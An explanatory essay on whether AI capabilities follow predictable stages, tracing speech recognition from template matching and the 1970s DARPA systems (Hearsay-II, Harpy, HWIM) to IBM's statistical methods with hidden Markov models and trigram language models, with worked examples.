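# Do AI capabilities develop in predictable stages? Speech recognition and multimodal systems

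## The three-stage account and the argument built on it

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken words into written text. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and most short histories divide the work into three stages. At first, people wrote rules for identifying sounds and words. Statistical models fitted to recordings then replaced these rules. Since the 2010s, neural networks have increasingly learned the whole conversion from sound to text. Deng and Liu (2018), in *Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing*, describe these stages as three "waves" and find the same waves in machine translation, computer vision and artificial intelligence generally.

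Some writers argue from this history that if one ability after another has moved from rules to statistics to neural networks, newer kinds of AI may follow a similar course. The obvious candidates are multimodal systems, which handle more than one kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound and video. Judging this forecast requires some history and a few distinctions, beginning with the difference between what a system can do and how it does it.

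### Capabilities and their measurement

A capability is a task that a system can do to a measured standard, whatever method it uses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define the task of speech recognition as mapping a sound waveform to the right string of words. The definition doesn't mention rules, probabilities or networks, so engineers can replace the method without changing the task. Their earliest example, a 1920s toy called Radio Rex, had no computer. It was a celluloid dog that jumped when sound energy at 500 hertz released a spring, and the vowel in "Rex" is strong at about that frequency.

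The usual standard for speech recognition is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, counts the words that the system substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on mat now". The system deleted the second "the" and inserted "now". Two errors in six spoken words give 2/6, or 33%. A perfect transcript scores zero, and a system that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

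One could also read that transcript as two substitutions, "mat" for "the" and "now" for "mat". The rate is 33% either way, but the errors are different. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) proposes a more accurate way of lining up transcripts so that researchers can study individual errors. The paper also criticizes the rate for counting every word equally. A system can improve its score by getting more of the frequent words that carry little meaning right, while still getting names and technical terms wrong.

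The choice of recordings matters as much as the formula. For roughly the best systems of 2023–24, Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Their figure for a collection of Swahili recordings is 51.2%. Speech recognition is therefore a family of capabilities, and anyone who claims that one method overtook another needs to specify the recordings.

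### What people supply and what comes from data

The three methods in the standard history differ in how much knowledge of the task people put in by hand.

In a rule-based method, people write that knowledge down. A phonetician might specify that a brief silence followed by a burst of hissing noise marks the "ch" at the end of "lunch", and a programmer would turn many such rules into code. Recordings help people think of rules and test them, but people still have to state the rules.

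In a statistical method, people choose the parts and features of a probability model, and an algorithm sets the model's numbers from data. The designers decide, for instance, that a word is a sequence of speech sounds, that certain measurements of the audio describe each sound, and that a separate component will estimate which words tend to follow which. The algorithm then estimates from transcribed recordings how probable each measurement is for each sound.

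An end-to-end method trains a single neural network to go directly from input to desired output, without separately built parts. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In an end-to-end recogniser, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the error signal passes back through the entire model, so all of it adjusts to the same goal. People still supply the recordings, the transcripts, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but they no longer have to define speech sounds for the system.

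Actual systems fit this account less neatly. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a literature review, treats "end-to-end" as a broad term that obscures practical complexities. Many systems with that label start from hand-designed audio features, and many do slightly better with a separately trained language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words.

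There are also hybrid systems, which combine parts of two approaches. The best-known kind puts a neural network inside a hidden Markov model, a probability model in which each unseen state in a sequence produces an observable sound feature. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* describes these hybrids as the best systems before fully end-to-end ones arrived, so the number of stages one finds in the history depends partly on how one classifies the hybrids.

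### Paradigms, from Kuhn to Dhar

Writers on AI often call these changes of method "paradigm shifts". The phrase comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely. Wray, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, separates three uses: a solved problem that serves as a template for others, a theory, and the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists' daily work. Kepler's model of the orbit of Mars is a paradigm in the first sense, because astronomers adapted it to other planets, moons and comets. Kuhn later called such templates exemplars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and is the standard for judging solutions.

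On Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they solve puzzles using the current paradigm and do not question it. They set aside or explain away results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, rival approaches compete, and the field may adopt a new paradigm because it solves problems the old one could not. Something is usually lost in the change, since the new paradigm may fail to explain things the old one explained.

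In AI, a paradigm is a shared way of building systems for a task, including standard examples, tools and a measure of success. Kuhn's concept fits AI imperfectly, since he was writing about the natural sciences and, as Wray notes, did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. Kuhn also held that rival paradigms lack a common measure, because the standards for judging work change along with the paradigm. But speech researchers who accept the word error rate have a common measure, and can use it to compare a rule-based system and a neural one on the same recordings.

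Kuhn's theory also lacks a direction, which a forecaster would want. Kuhn compared scientific change to biological evolution, which moves away from earlier forms without heading for any particular later one. A follower of Kuhn can expect another paradigm to replace today's eventually, but cannot predict which one.

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar (2023) borrows Kuhn's scheme and gives it a direction. Dhar divides the history of AI into four paradigms and asks what held each one back.

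Expert systems, which Dhar dates from the 1960s to the late 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as IF/THEN rules. Getting reliable rules out of experts could take years. Large sets of rules also became brittle, because a rule that made sense alone could have unintended effects among hundreds of others. Machine learning avoided this "knowledge engineering bottleneck" by finding relationships in examples, but it created a new one. Before a program could use a medical scan, people had to describe it in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver", and they also had to label the outcomes.

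Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, learned its own features from raw images, sound and text. Its models were still tuned to one task, and a model trained to predict pneumonia from one hospital's cases would not necessarily work at another. Dhar's fourth paradigm, "general intelligence", rests on pre-trained models such as GPT-3, which learn from broad, largely unprepared data and then serve many purposes. This paradigm has not yet ended. Dhar identifies trust as its main problem, because people cannot see how such models reach their answers or be sure the answers are right.

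| Paradigm | Knowledge source | Data curation | What held it back, according to Dhar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Human | High | Extracting and maintaining rules |
| Machine learning | + Databases | Medium | Designing features and labelling data |
| Deep learning | + Sensory | Low | Models tuned to a single task |
| General intelligence | + Everything | Minimal | Trust (current paradigm) |

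The plus signs mean "in addition to the previous case". With each row of the table, the sources of knowledge widen and people do less work to prepare the data. Expert systems, machine learning and deep learning correspond roughly to the rule-based, statistical and end-to-end methods in speech recognition, though Dhar's machine learning is broader than the statistical stage because it includes early neural networks and IF/THEN rules that a program learned from data. The general intelligence paradigm has no counterpart in the three-stage account.

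In the journal version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar says that old and new paradigms can coexist, and rates deep learning as far better than its predecessors at perception but worse at explanation.

A stage, then, is a period in which one paradigm gives the best results in a domain. The paradigm's methods may have appeared much earlier. For example, researchers published a neural technique for representing words as lists of numbers in 2001, but Deng and Liu report that more than ten years passed before anyone showed it was useful on a large scale.

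### The argument in four premises

The three-stage account is commonly taught. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of AI's first seventy years, divides language processing into eras of rules, probabilistic models and deep learning, and likens this to the development of computer vision. Yang and Choi's Stanford course on language processing opens with the field's "paradigm shifts" (*Introduction and the History of NLP*, 2026).

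*Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, an undated blog post, distinguishes three eras: hand-designed features with a simple learned model in the 2000s, neural networks trained on human-labelled data in the 2010s, and large networks trained without such labels in the 2020s. According to the post, each era ended when researchers found a way around its bottleneck instead of widening it. For example, they stopped designing features by hand instead of designing better ones. The post extrapolates from this pattern to a fourth era, in which a single system works across all kinds of data and no longer needs a separate phase of training to adjust it to its users' needs, but concedes that it is "risky to extrapolate based on three datapoints". Its three eras also differ from Deng and Liu's because they leave out hand-written rules and split the neural period in two.

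Set out in full, the argument from the history of speech recognition to the future of multimodal systems has four premises:

1. Speech recognition passed through three stages in order: rule-based, statistical and end-to-end.
2. Other domains, such as translation and vision, passed through the same stages in the same order.
3. A general cause explains this order, and the cause still operates.
4. Multimodal systems are subject to that cause.

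If all four hold, people can predict the stages multimodal systems will go through. They might expect, for example, that single networks trained on every kind of data from the start will replace systems that join a separately trained image encoder to a language model.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims, which can be checked against records of which methods gave the best results and when. The pattern they describe could have many explanations. Speech, vision and translation researchers read one another's papers and used similar computers, so their fields might have changed in step through borrowing. The argument therefore needs premise 3, that the pattern has a general cause. One candidate is the cost of human labour, which falls from one paradigm to the next in Dhar's table. Another is the growth of computing power, the theme of Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". The argument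 also needs premise 4, that the cause, whichever it is, applies to systems that combine several kinds of data. The blog post mentions a possible complication here, which is that matched data, such as images with accurate descriptions, are in short supply.

### Order, date and level

"Predictable" can mean several things in this argument, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

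One might predict the order of methods, for example that end-to-end networks will follow statistical models. The four premises are most directly relevant to this kind of prediction, and they would support a forecast of which method comes next even if nobody could say when.

One might predict the date of a change, as the blog post does by counting one era per decade. Dates are hard to settle even in hindsight. *Artificial Intelligence* describes statistical methods gradually becoming the main tool of language processing in the 1970s, while Deng and Liu describe them as dominating the field from around 1990. Part of this gap may come from the difference between when a method spreads and when it becomes dominant.

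Or one might predict the level of performance, such as the word error rate a system will reach on a given set of recordings. The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computation. Dhar cites such laws for language models, whose accuracy at predicting the next word improves as all three grow. The journal version adds that the laws imply continued progress towards general intelligence only if next-word prediction is a good proxy for it. A scaling law also describes a method researchers already have, so an engineer could use one to forecast next year's error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point without foreseeing that a different method was about to take over.

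## Speech recognition from hand-written knowledge

The earliest working speech recognizers compared sounds with stored examples, contrary to the argument's first premise that the field began with hand-written rules. Researchers relied much more on hand-written knowledge in the 1970s, when they moved from recognizing single words to recognizing whole sentences.

### Templates and time warping

In *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits*, Davis, Biddulph and Balashek (1952) of Bell Laboratories described a machine that recognised the ten spoken digits. It became known as Audrey, for Automatic Digit Recognizer. They reported an accuracy of 97 to 99% on a single person's voice. The circuit split the sound into two frequency bands and estimated the main frequency in each by counting how often the signal crossed zero. It held one standard pattern for each digit and selected the digit whose pattern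 matched best. An engineer had to readjust it for every new speaker.

Audrey's stored patterns were an early form of template. A template-matching system stores a recording of each word as a sequence of measurements, compares a new utterance with every recording and picks the closest. But people say the same word at different speeds, so the tenth measurement of a slow "seven" may correspond to the fifth of a fast one.

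Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching and compressing the two sequences until they line up. Suppose a single number describes the sound at each instant, and the template for a word is 1, 5, 2. A slow speaker might produce 1, 1, 5, 5, 2, 2. If the program compares the sequences position by position, they disagree from the second number on. Time warping lets one instant in the template match several in the utterance, or the reverse, as long as neither sequence runs backwards. The program fills in a grid using this formula:

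D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

Here d(i, j) is the difference between instant i of the utterance and instant j of the template, and D(i, j) is the lowest total difference of any alignment that ends by pairing those two instants. The last cell of the grid gives the distance between the utterance and the template, which is 0 in the example. The distance to another word's template, 1, 2, 5, is 7, so the program chooses the first word. This method of building the best complete answer from the best partial answers is called dynamic programming.

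The method worked well on words spoken one at a time. *Lecture 10* (Hasegawa-Johnson) describes a Soviet experiment of 1970 that used it on 203 words, with a second recording of each word for training. *Isolated and Connected Word Recognition* (Rabiner and Levinson, 1981) reports that by 1981 several companies were selling recognisers for isolated words that scored above 95% once a user had trained them. The alignment took a lot of computation, which Brown and Rabiner (1982) tried to reduce in *An Adaptive, Ordered, Graph Search Technique for Dynamic Time Warping*. *Introduction to Speech Processing* (Gutierrez-Osuna) points out that template systems also made poor use of information about how speech varies. A single recording of a word doesn't show which variations are common.

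Templates do not fit the three-stage account. Template matching is not rule-based, because the differences between words such as "five" and "nine" come from recordings, not from rules that someone wrote down. A basic template system also has no probability model, so it is not statistical. Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, avoids this problem by placing templates and rules in one early era as competing approaches. Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, describes the change of the late 1970s and early 1980s as a move from templates to statistical models, and does not mention rules. For isolated words, then, the method that statistical models replaced was largely template matching.

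### The American programme of 1971 to 1976

Continuous speech, in which words run together without pauses, was much harder. *Machine recognition of human language*, a survey from the 1960s, reported that no machine could recognise it and that one was unlikely to do so before the decade ended. In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories publicly attacked the whole field. In 1971, a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a five-year research programme, and DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid for it.

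The group's target was a system that accepted connected speech from many cooperative speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, in a quiet room with a good microphone. The system could adjust slightly to each speaker. It had to make semantic errors on fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The group also permitted an artificial syntax and a tightly limited task, so designers could write a grammar that fixed in advance which sentences a user could say.

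A semantic error is a mistake about what the speaker wants. If a system gets a small word wrong but still sends the right request to its database, the sentence counts as correct. In one test of Hearsay-II, a system built for the programme at Carnegie Mellon University, 19% of sentences contained at least one wrong word but only 9% led to a wrong request. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the word error rates of later systems.

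Newell's group recommended that systems use many more kinds of knowledge, and an experiment with human experts gave this some support. Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens asked experts to read spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. *Speech Understanding Research* (Bates, Colarusso and colleagues, 1974) reports that the experts made errors in about 25% of their partial phonetic transcriptions when they had only the pictures. When they could also use vocabulary, grammar and meaning, they identified 96% of the words. The research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) made this performance the target for its own system.

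### How Hearsay-II recognised a sentence

Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes it as a set of independent programs called knowledge sources, each handling one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, pronunciation or grammar. The programs posted guesses, called hypotheses, on a shared data structure called the blackboard instead of calling one another directly. The blackboard had separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases, and each hypothesis had a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. A scheduler chose which program to run next, based mainly on how promising the hypotheses were.

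The worked example is a spoken question lasting 2.25 seconds, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One knowledge source divided the sound into segments and compared each with 98 labels for speech sounds. Another grouped the segments into broad types of syllable, and a third looked up words containing those syllables. This produced 90 candidate words, but only "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" were correct. "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

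The system then looked for neighbouring candidates that the grammar allowed together. This gave it four starting points, or "islands": "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). Only "are" and "and Feldman" were right.

From each promising island, the system predicted neighbouring words and checked them against the sound. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and the sound check eliminated 277 of them. Of the rest, "Reddy" scored highest with 85, while the correct word, "any", scored 65. The scheduler did not immediately extend "are Reddy" but switched to the other end of the sentence, where the grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman". Of these, 24 passed the check, and "Feigenbaum" scored highest with 80. The system abandoned "eight" when it could not extend it. Working backwards from "Feigenbaum",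 it chose "by" over "about", "cite" and "not", and then added "any".

The blackboard now held two overlapping phrases, "are any" and "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman". The system merged them into a complete sentence rated 85 and discarded several dozen alternatives that were unlikely to rate higher. It briefly explored others, such as "are Reddy cited by", then stopped. A final program turned the sentence into a request to narrow an existing list of articles to those by the two authors.

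In this example, grammar and the rest of the sentence made up for a serious error in matching the sound. Accuracy also depended on how the system chose which actions to run. In one experiment, Hearsay-II got 29% of sentences wrong when the scheduler chose the most promising actions, and 48% when it ran every available action without ranking them. The selective version also used less than half the processing time.

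### HWIM and the final results

BBN's system for the programme was HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", which handled questions about travel planning. Like Hearsay-II, it proposed words from the sound, used a grammar to predict neighbouring words and joined adjacent phrases. Unlike the parts of Hearsay-II, its parts called one another directly, under a central control program. Hearsay-II's designers invented formulas for merging ratings from different knowledge sources, while HWIM's designers measured how reliable each source was on test data and combined the scores using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

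The table gives the programme's final results, from 1976, taken from a comparison that Erman and colleagues reproduce. The branching factor is roughly the average number of words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1,000 | not set | under 10% | about 300 |
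| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM's high error rate is weak evidence against its design, because its grammar allowed far more words at each point and its designers did not tune it to individual speakers. Hearsay-II's 9% comes from one speaker and 22 sentences, so it amounts to about two mistakes. Comparing Hearsay-II with Harpy is fairer, since both ran on the same task and test data. Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, was more accurate and about three times as fast, and it was the only system that clearly met the targets.

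### Harpy and beam search

Hearsay-II selected which knowledge to apply while processing a sentence. Harpy's designers did most of that work in advance. A program converted the grammar into a network of words, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and applied hand-written "juncture rules" for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path through it was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence, so recognising speech meant finding the path that best matched the sound.

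Checking every path in full would have taken too long, so Harpy used beam search. It worked through the sound one segment at a time, keeping a set of partial paths, each with a score. At every segment it did the following:

1. It extended each surviving path to the nodes that could come next.
2. It added a score for how well each new node matched the segment.
3. If several paths reached the same node, it kept only the best one, as in dynamic time warping.
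4. It dropped every path whose score was worse than the leader's by more than a fixed margin.

Suppose the grammar allows "please help" and "please show", which share a path through "please". If the next segment sounds much more like "sh" than "h", Harpy drops "help". If the segment is unclear, Harpy keeps both and uses later sounds to choose between them. The beam is therefore wider where the speech is less clear. Harpy usually had to match only about 3% of the network's nodes. The method can fail if a badly pronounced word pushes the correct path outside the margin, because Harpy cannot recover a path it has dropped.

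Erman and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. It searched efficiently enough to keep doubtful paths under consideration for longer. Its juncture rules were better, though Hearsay-II could have used the same ones. Its developers had also tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test took little computing. The result therefore favours Harpy's design, but less strongly than the error rates alone suggest.

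### Was Harpy rule-based?

People wrote Harpy's grammar and juncture rules, but *The Harpy speech recognition system* (Lowerre, 1976) also describes "semi-automatic techniques" for learning pronunciations and sound templates from recordings. Harpy took the idea of a single network from Dragon, an earlier statistical system at Carnegie Mellon. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Harpy left out Dragon's transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each step through the network.

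Harpy combined rule-based knowledge of language with knowledge of sounds that came largely from templates fitted to data. Its architecture was close to that of the statistical systems that followed, but it was not fully statistical because it had no learned probabilities for what follows what. It belongs to the rule-based stage if classified by the source of most of its linguistic knowledge, and to the next stage if classified by its design. The classification matters because Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" presents this contest as a victory of statistical methods over human knowledge.

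Hearsay-II also combined hand-written knowledge with statistics. A program had estimated the probabilities in its syllable rules from hand-labelled recordings, and Hearsay-II used statistics to rate word sequences. Since even the best-known knowledge-based system contained learned probabilities, premise 1 can only mean that hand-written knowledge dominated these systems, not that researchers used rules first and discovered statistics later.

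Harpy's search method, beam search, remained in use long after its grammar. Huang, Baker and Reddy, in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, call it the most widely used technique of its kind for decades. Ney and Ortmanns (1999), in *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition*, write that some experts of the 1970s had expected progress to come from abandoning such "primitive techniques". They quote Klatt as saying that searching a graph of expected sounds might strike a specialist as naïve and foolish, but could work very well if the graph contained the right acoustic and phonetic details. Erman and colleagues had expected Harpy's simple network to run into trouble as tasks required more complex knowledge, and predicted that researchers would increasingly choose the Hearsay-II approach.

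### Why hand-written knowledge stopped paying

Hand-written knowledge clearly helped within the limits set in 1971. Reddy calls speech understanding one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made systems both faster and more accurate. Problems arose when researchers wanted to relax those limits.

One weakness was the early step of turning sound into labels. Hearsay-II's initial word search found only about 75% of the spoken words, and it ranked the correct words it found between fourth and fifth on average, among roughly 20 competitors. Bates and colleagues report the same problem in BBN's earlier system. At reasonable settings, it produced about 20 false word matches for every correct one, and no setting caught all the correct words without overwhelming the system with false ones. Later programs had to repair these errors using grammar and meaning, which worked best when the grammar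 left few possibilities. When Hearsay-II's branching factor rose from 33 to 46, its semantic error rose from 9% to 26%. Huang, Baker and Reddy point out that statistical systems later removed the need for a separate labelling step because they could weigh sounds, words and grammar together.

Combining scores was another weakness. One knowledge source might rate a word at 80 because it fitted the sound, while another rated it low on grammatical grounds, and somebody had to decide how much weight to give each. Hearsay-II's designers chose formulas for this by judgement and set the scheduler's priorities by watching trial runs. Harpy's designers set the width of the beam by trial and error. Every new knowledge source could make the existing weights unsuitable. HWIM calibrated its scores by measuring reliability from data, which was more principled but already a step towards statistics.

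Hand-written knowledge also took a lot of labour. Over three years, Hearsay-II's developers wrote about 40 knowledge sources, each taking one or two people between two months and three years. About eight full-time researchers worked on them, while two programmers maintained the underlying software. The first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of just 250 words. By September, the team had replaced its knowledge sources with a substantially different set.

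Much of this work was specific to the task. The grammar for questions about abstracts had categories such as "Author" and "Publisher", which would be little use for booking a flight. Harpy's developers could reuse their compiler, but they needed a new grammar for each task, and the compiled network grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy expected difficulty with vocabularies above 10,000 words, but thought better use of computer storage would overcome it. Even with enough storage for a larger network, somebody still had to write the grammar. IBM was already funding research that relied much less on such restrictions.

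## Statistical speech recognition

IBM set up its speech group in early 1972, the year after the American programme began. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) says the company worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of it. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group that summer, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Only four of the group's first members knew anything about speech.

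James Baker was developing a similar approach as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where Hearsay-II was also built. He described his system, Dragon, in his thesis of April 1975, the year before Harpy met the programme's targets. The first statistical recognisers are as old as the best-known knowledge-based ones, but they took more than ten years to become the dominant approach.

### Choosing the most probable words

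Jelinek's group pictured speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has a sentence in mind, the act of speaking turns it into sound, and the recogniser has to work back to the sentence. Its best guess is the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound. Bayes' theorem rewrites that probability in terms that are easier to estimate:

P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

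The denominator is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore it and look for the W that maximises P(sound | W) × P(W). The acoustic model gives the first factor, the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The language model gives the second, the probability that someone would say W.

Suppose a recording fits "two chips sailed" twice as well as "two ships sailed", but the language model gives "two ships sailed" 100 times the probability. Multiplying the two ratios makes "ships" the more likely word by 50 to 1.

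Hearsay-II's designers had to invent formulas to weigh a good match in sound against a poor fit in grammar. Statistical recognisers expressed both as probabilities and multiplied them. Engineers could still adjust by hand how much weight each model had, and Aalto University's *Introduction to ASR* lists too much weight on the language model as a common source of errors. Another practical advantage of separate models, as Schlüter (2017) points out in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, is that the language model can learn from ordinary text, and only the acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts.

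### Hidden Markov models

The acoustic model was usually a set of hidden Markov models. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, had worked out the theory in the late 1960s. Makhoul and Schwartz's *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* describes a version in which each speech sound has three states, corresponding roughly to its beginning, middle and end. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves forward, and the state it is in then emits a sound feature. The model represents a drawn-out vowel by staying in the same states for longer, which lets it handle the differences in speed that template systems had handled with time warping. The states are "hidden" because an observer has only the sounds, and several paths through the states could have produced them.

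A model with two states and two possible sounds, A and B, can show the calculation. The model starts in state 1. At each step it stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to state 2 with probability 0.4, and it never leaves state 2. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while state 2 emits A with probability 0.3 and B with 0.7. To find the probability of the sequence A, B, B, the program works forward one sound at a time. For each state, it stores the probability that the model has produced the sounds so far and ended in that state.

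| | After A | After A, B | After A, B, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 | 0.096 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 | (0.096 × 0.4 + 0.224 × 1) × 0.7 = 0.184 |

The last column adds up to about 0.195, the probability of the whole sequence. This method is called the forward algorithm. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them because each column depends only on the one before it. A recogniser for single words could run this calculation on each word's model, multiply each result by that word's own probability and choose the word with the largest product.

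For whole sentences, a recogniser usually has to find the single most probable path. The Viterbi algorithm does this with the same table as the forward algorithm, but keeps the largest incoming value instead of adding the values up. In the example, the best path is 1, 2, 2, with a probability of 0.157. The program records where each value came from and traces the path backwards at the end. Jelinek's group used this method knowing that it could miss the most probable sentence, since a sentence's probability may come from many moderately probable paths rather than one highly probable path.

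*Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) applied the idea to grammar, pronunciations and sound segments together. Baker's system, Dragon, joined all three into a single network and followed every path through it in parallel. An unclear word early in the sentence therefore could not rule out the right answer, as it could in a system that pursued its most promising guess first. Following every path took a lot of computing time. By Baker's formula, the largest of his five networks, with 2,356 states, needed about three minutes of processing for each second of speech.

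In a test of 102 utterances, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, Dragon recognised 83% of words and 49% of complete utterances correctly. Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best recogniser of the American programme. His judgement is hard to reconcile with Harpy's 5% semantic error rate on a 1,011-word vocabulary, even allowing for the different measures.

### Training

To set a model's probabilities, one would like to know which state produced each sound in the training recordings. Then one could simply count. But the states are hidden, and working out which ones were likely requires the probabilities. Expectation-maximisation gets around this by alternating between the two:

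1. Start with rough guesses for the probabilities.
2. Use them to calculate how likely each path is, given the recording.
3. Count transitions and sounds along every path, weighting each path by its likelihood.
4. Turn the counts into new probabilities and repeat.

In the example, three paths can produce A, B, B. Given those sounds, the path 1, 2, 2 has a probability of 80%, the path 1, 1, 2 has 14% and the path 1, 1, 1 has 6%. When the paths are weighted by these probabilities, the model stays in state 1 an average of 0.256 times and leaves it an average of 0.941 times. The new probability of staying is 0.256 / (0.256 + 0.941), or about 0.21, down from 0.6. Once the sound probabilities are updated in the same way, the probability of A, B, B rises from 0.195 to about 0.655. A real system would use thousands of sentences, because three sounds are far too few to learn from.

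Baker's thesis cites a proof that no round of this procedure can make the training recordings less probable under the model. The procedure can still settle on values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Its great practical advantage was that it needed only a transcript of each recording and a pronunciation dictionary, so nobody had to mark where each sound began and ended.

The early IBM system reduced each hundredth of a second of sound to one of 200 standard symbols, which threw away detail. Jelinek's group later modelled the measurements directly with Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, and a mixture is a weighted sum of several:

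p(x | state) = c₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + c₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Here x is a measurement of the sound, each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread σ, and the weights c add up to 1. If men and women produce a vowel at two typical frequencies, a mixture of two curves can peak at both, whereas a single curve would peak between them, where few speakers are. Huang, Baker and Reddy report that the best systems typically used hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures until 2010.

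### Trigrams and Tangora

IBM's group also started with an artificial language, using a grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and needed a language model for them. One of its linguists had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never produced one.

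At the suggestion of John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, the group used trigrams instead. An n-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it, so a trigram model looks back two words. The simplest estimate is a ratio of counts:

P(port | ships in) = count of "ships in port" / count of "ships in"

The trouble is that many perfectly good trigrams never occur in the training text. The formula gives them a probability of zero, and the recogniser would then be certain to get them wrong. The group's first remedy was to blend three estimates:

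P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Each f is a frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose "ships in port" never occurs, but "port" follows "in" 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the blended probability is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0061. This is small but not zero, so the recogniser can still choose the phrase.

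The resulting system, Tangora, took its name from a champion typist. Users had to pause between words and train the system to their own voices. The group had promised management that the system would keep up with a speaker by 1984. The group expected grammar to improve on trigrams, but adding parts of speech, such as noun and verb, to the prediction didn't help.

IBM also replaced the branching factor, which Jelinek considered a false measure of difficulty, with perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about the next word. Ten equally likely digits have a perplexity of 10. If one digit is much more common than the others, the perplexity falls, although ten words are still permitted.

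### What people still supplied

People still do a large part of the work in a statistical speech system. Someone had to choose the set of speech sounds, about 50 at IBM, and write a dictionary that spelled each word in those sounds, such as T EI B L for "table". Because neighbouring sounds affect one another, IBM's group modelled each sound separately for each combination of preceding and following sounds, a unit called a triphone. Fifty sounds give 125,000 possible triphones (50³), far too many to estimate, so a program grouped similar contexts.

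People also designed the sound features. A typical system measured the energy at each frequency over about 20 milliseconds, moved on by 10 and measured again. Engineers then converted the frequencies to the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + frequency / 700)

This gives the range from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz almost twice as much room as the range from 3,000 to 4,000. They took logarithms of the energies and transformed the results again to get a short list of numbers that a Gaussian mixture could model easily.

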